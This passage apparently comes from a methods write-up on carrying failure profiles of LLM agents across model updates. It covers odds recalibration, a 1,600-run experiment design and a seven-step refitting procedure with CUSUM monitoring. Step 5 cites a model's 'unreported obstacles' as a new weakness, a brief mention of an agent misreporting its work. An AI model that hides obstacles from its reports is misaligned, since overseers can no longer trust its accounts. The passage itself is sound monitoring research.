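If b is close to 1, the old model still ranks runs correctly and only the overall level of risk has changed. For example, a = −0.69 halves the odds of failure, so the old forecasts of 13% for runs with a test and 55% for runs without one become 7% and 38%. If b is close to 0, the old forecasts no longer distinguish runs that fail from runs that succeed, and the modeller has to start again. With b fixed at 1, a hundred new runs with about 20 failures are enough to estimate the change in odds to within a factor of roughly 1.6.

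### Testing a profile across an update

None of these studies fits a failure profile to one version of an LLM and then tests its predictions on the next. The experiment would need two sets of tasks, A and B, one harness and both versions:

| Profile fitted to | Tested on | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, tasks A | Old version, tasks B | Accuracy without an update |
| Old version, tasks A | New version, tasks B | Accuracy after the update |
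| New version, tasks A | New version, tasks B | Accuracy after a complete refit |
| Nothing; uses the new version's average failure rate | New version, tasks B | The baseline to beat |

With 40 tasks in each set and ten repeats, this takes 1,600 runs. The difference between the second and third rows shows how much worse the predictions are without refitting. The drop from the first row to the second is a less reliable measure of this, because the new version's failures may be harder to predict with any profile. Testing the old profile on an unrelated LLM would also help, and would add 400 runs. If the profile predicts the next version's failures no better than the unrelated LLM's, there is no point in carrying it forward.

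The experiment should cover several updates, because we can't tell from the effects of one what the next will do. Model families with frequent releases are the easiest to use. For instance, GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 would provide two updates.

### A refitting procedure

Until such results exist, a developer can treat each update as a small experiment.

1. **Run a fixed set of tasks with the old LLM just before the switch.** Older logs are a poor substitute, because Gupta and colleagues found that server speed, time limits and similar details each move Terminal-Bench scores by 5 to 10 points. The tasks should be private, so that the new LLM can't have trained on them, and should include some that the old LLM always failed.
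2. **Repeat the tasks with the new LLM and change nothing else.** Check a sample of the labels by hand before comparing anything, in case the new LLM does familiar things through different tools.
3. **Compare the residuals.** If the old model's forecasts are too high or too low by a similar amount everywhere, adjust a and keep the rest. If the errors are concentrated in certain kinds of runs, the entries for those runs need attention.
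4. **Test each profile entry in runs that meet its condition.** If a behaviour that used to occur in 30% of such runs doesn't appear in 60 new ones, its frequency is probably below 5%, and the entry can go. If it appears in 6 of the 60, keep the entry with the new frequency. Confirm surprising changes with fresh runs, since a few may be due to chance.
5. **Read the failed runs that the old model rated as safe.** The old profile has no entry for a new weakness, such as GPT-6.2's unreported obstacles, so these runs are the best place to find one.
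6. **Switch off the harness fixes linked to retired entries, one at a time.** Remove a fix for good if the new LLM does as well without it.
7. **Refit, then validate on tasks that played no part in the earlier steps.** Set new alarm thresholds from the new LLM's successful runs, and restart the CUSUM test on live residuals to catch changes that nobody announces.
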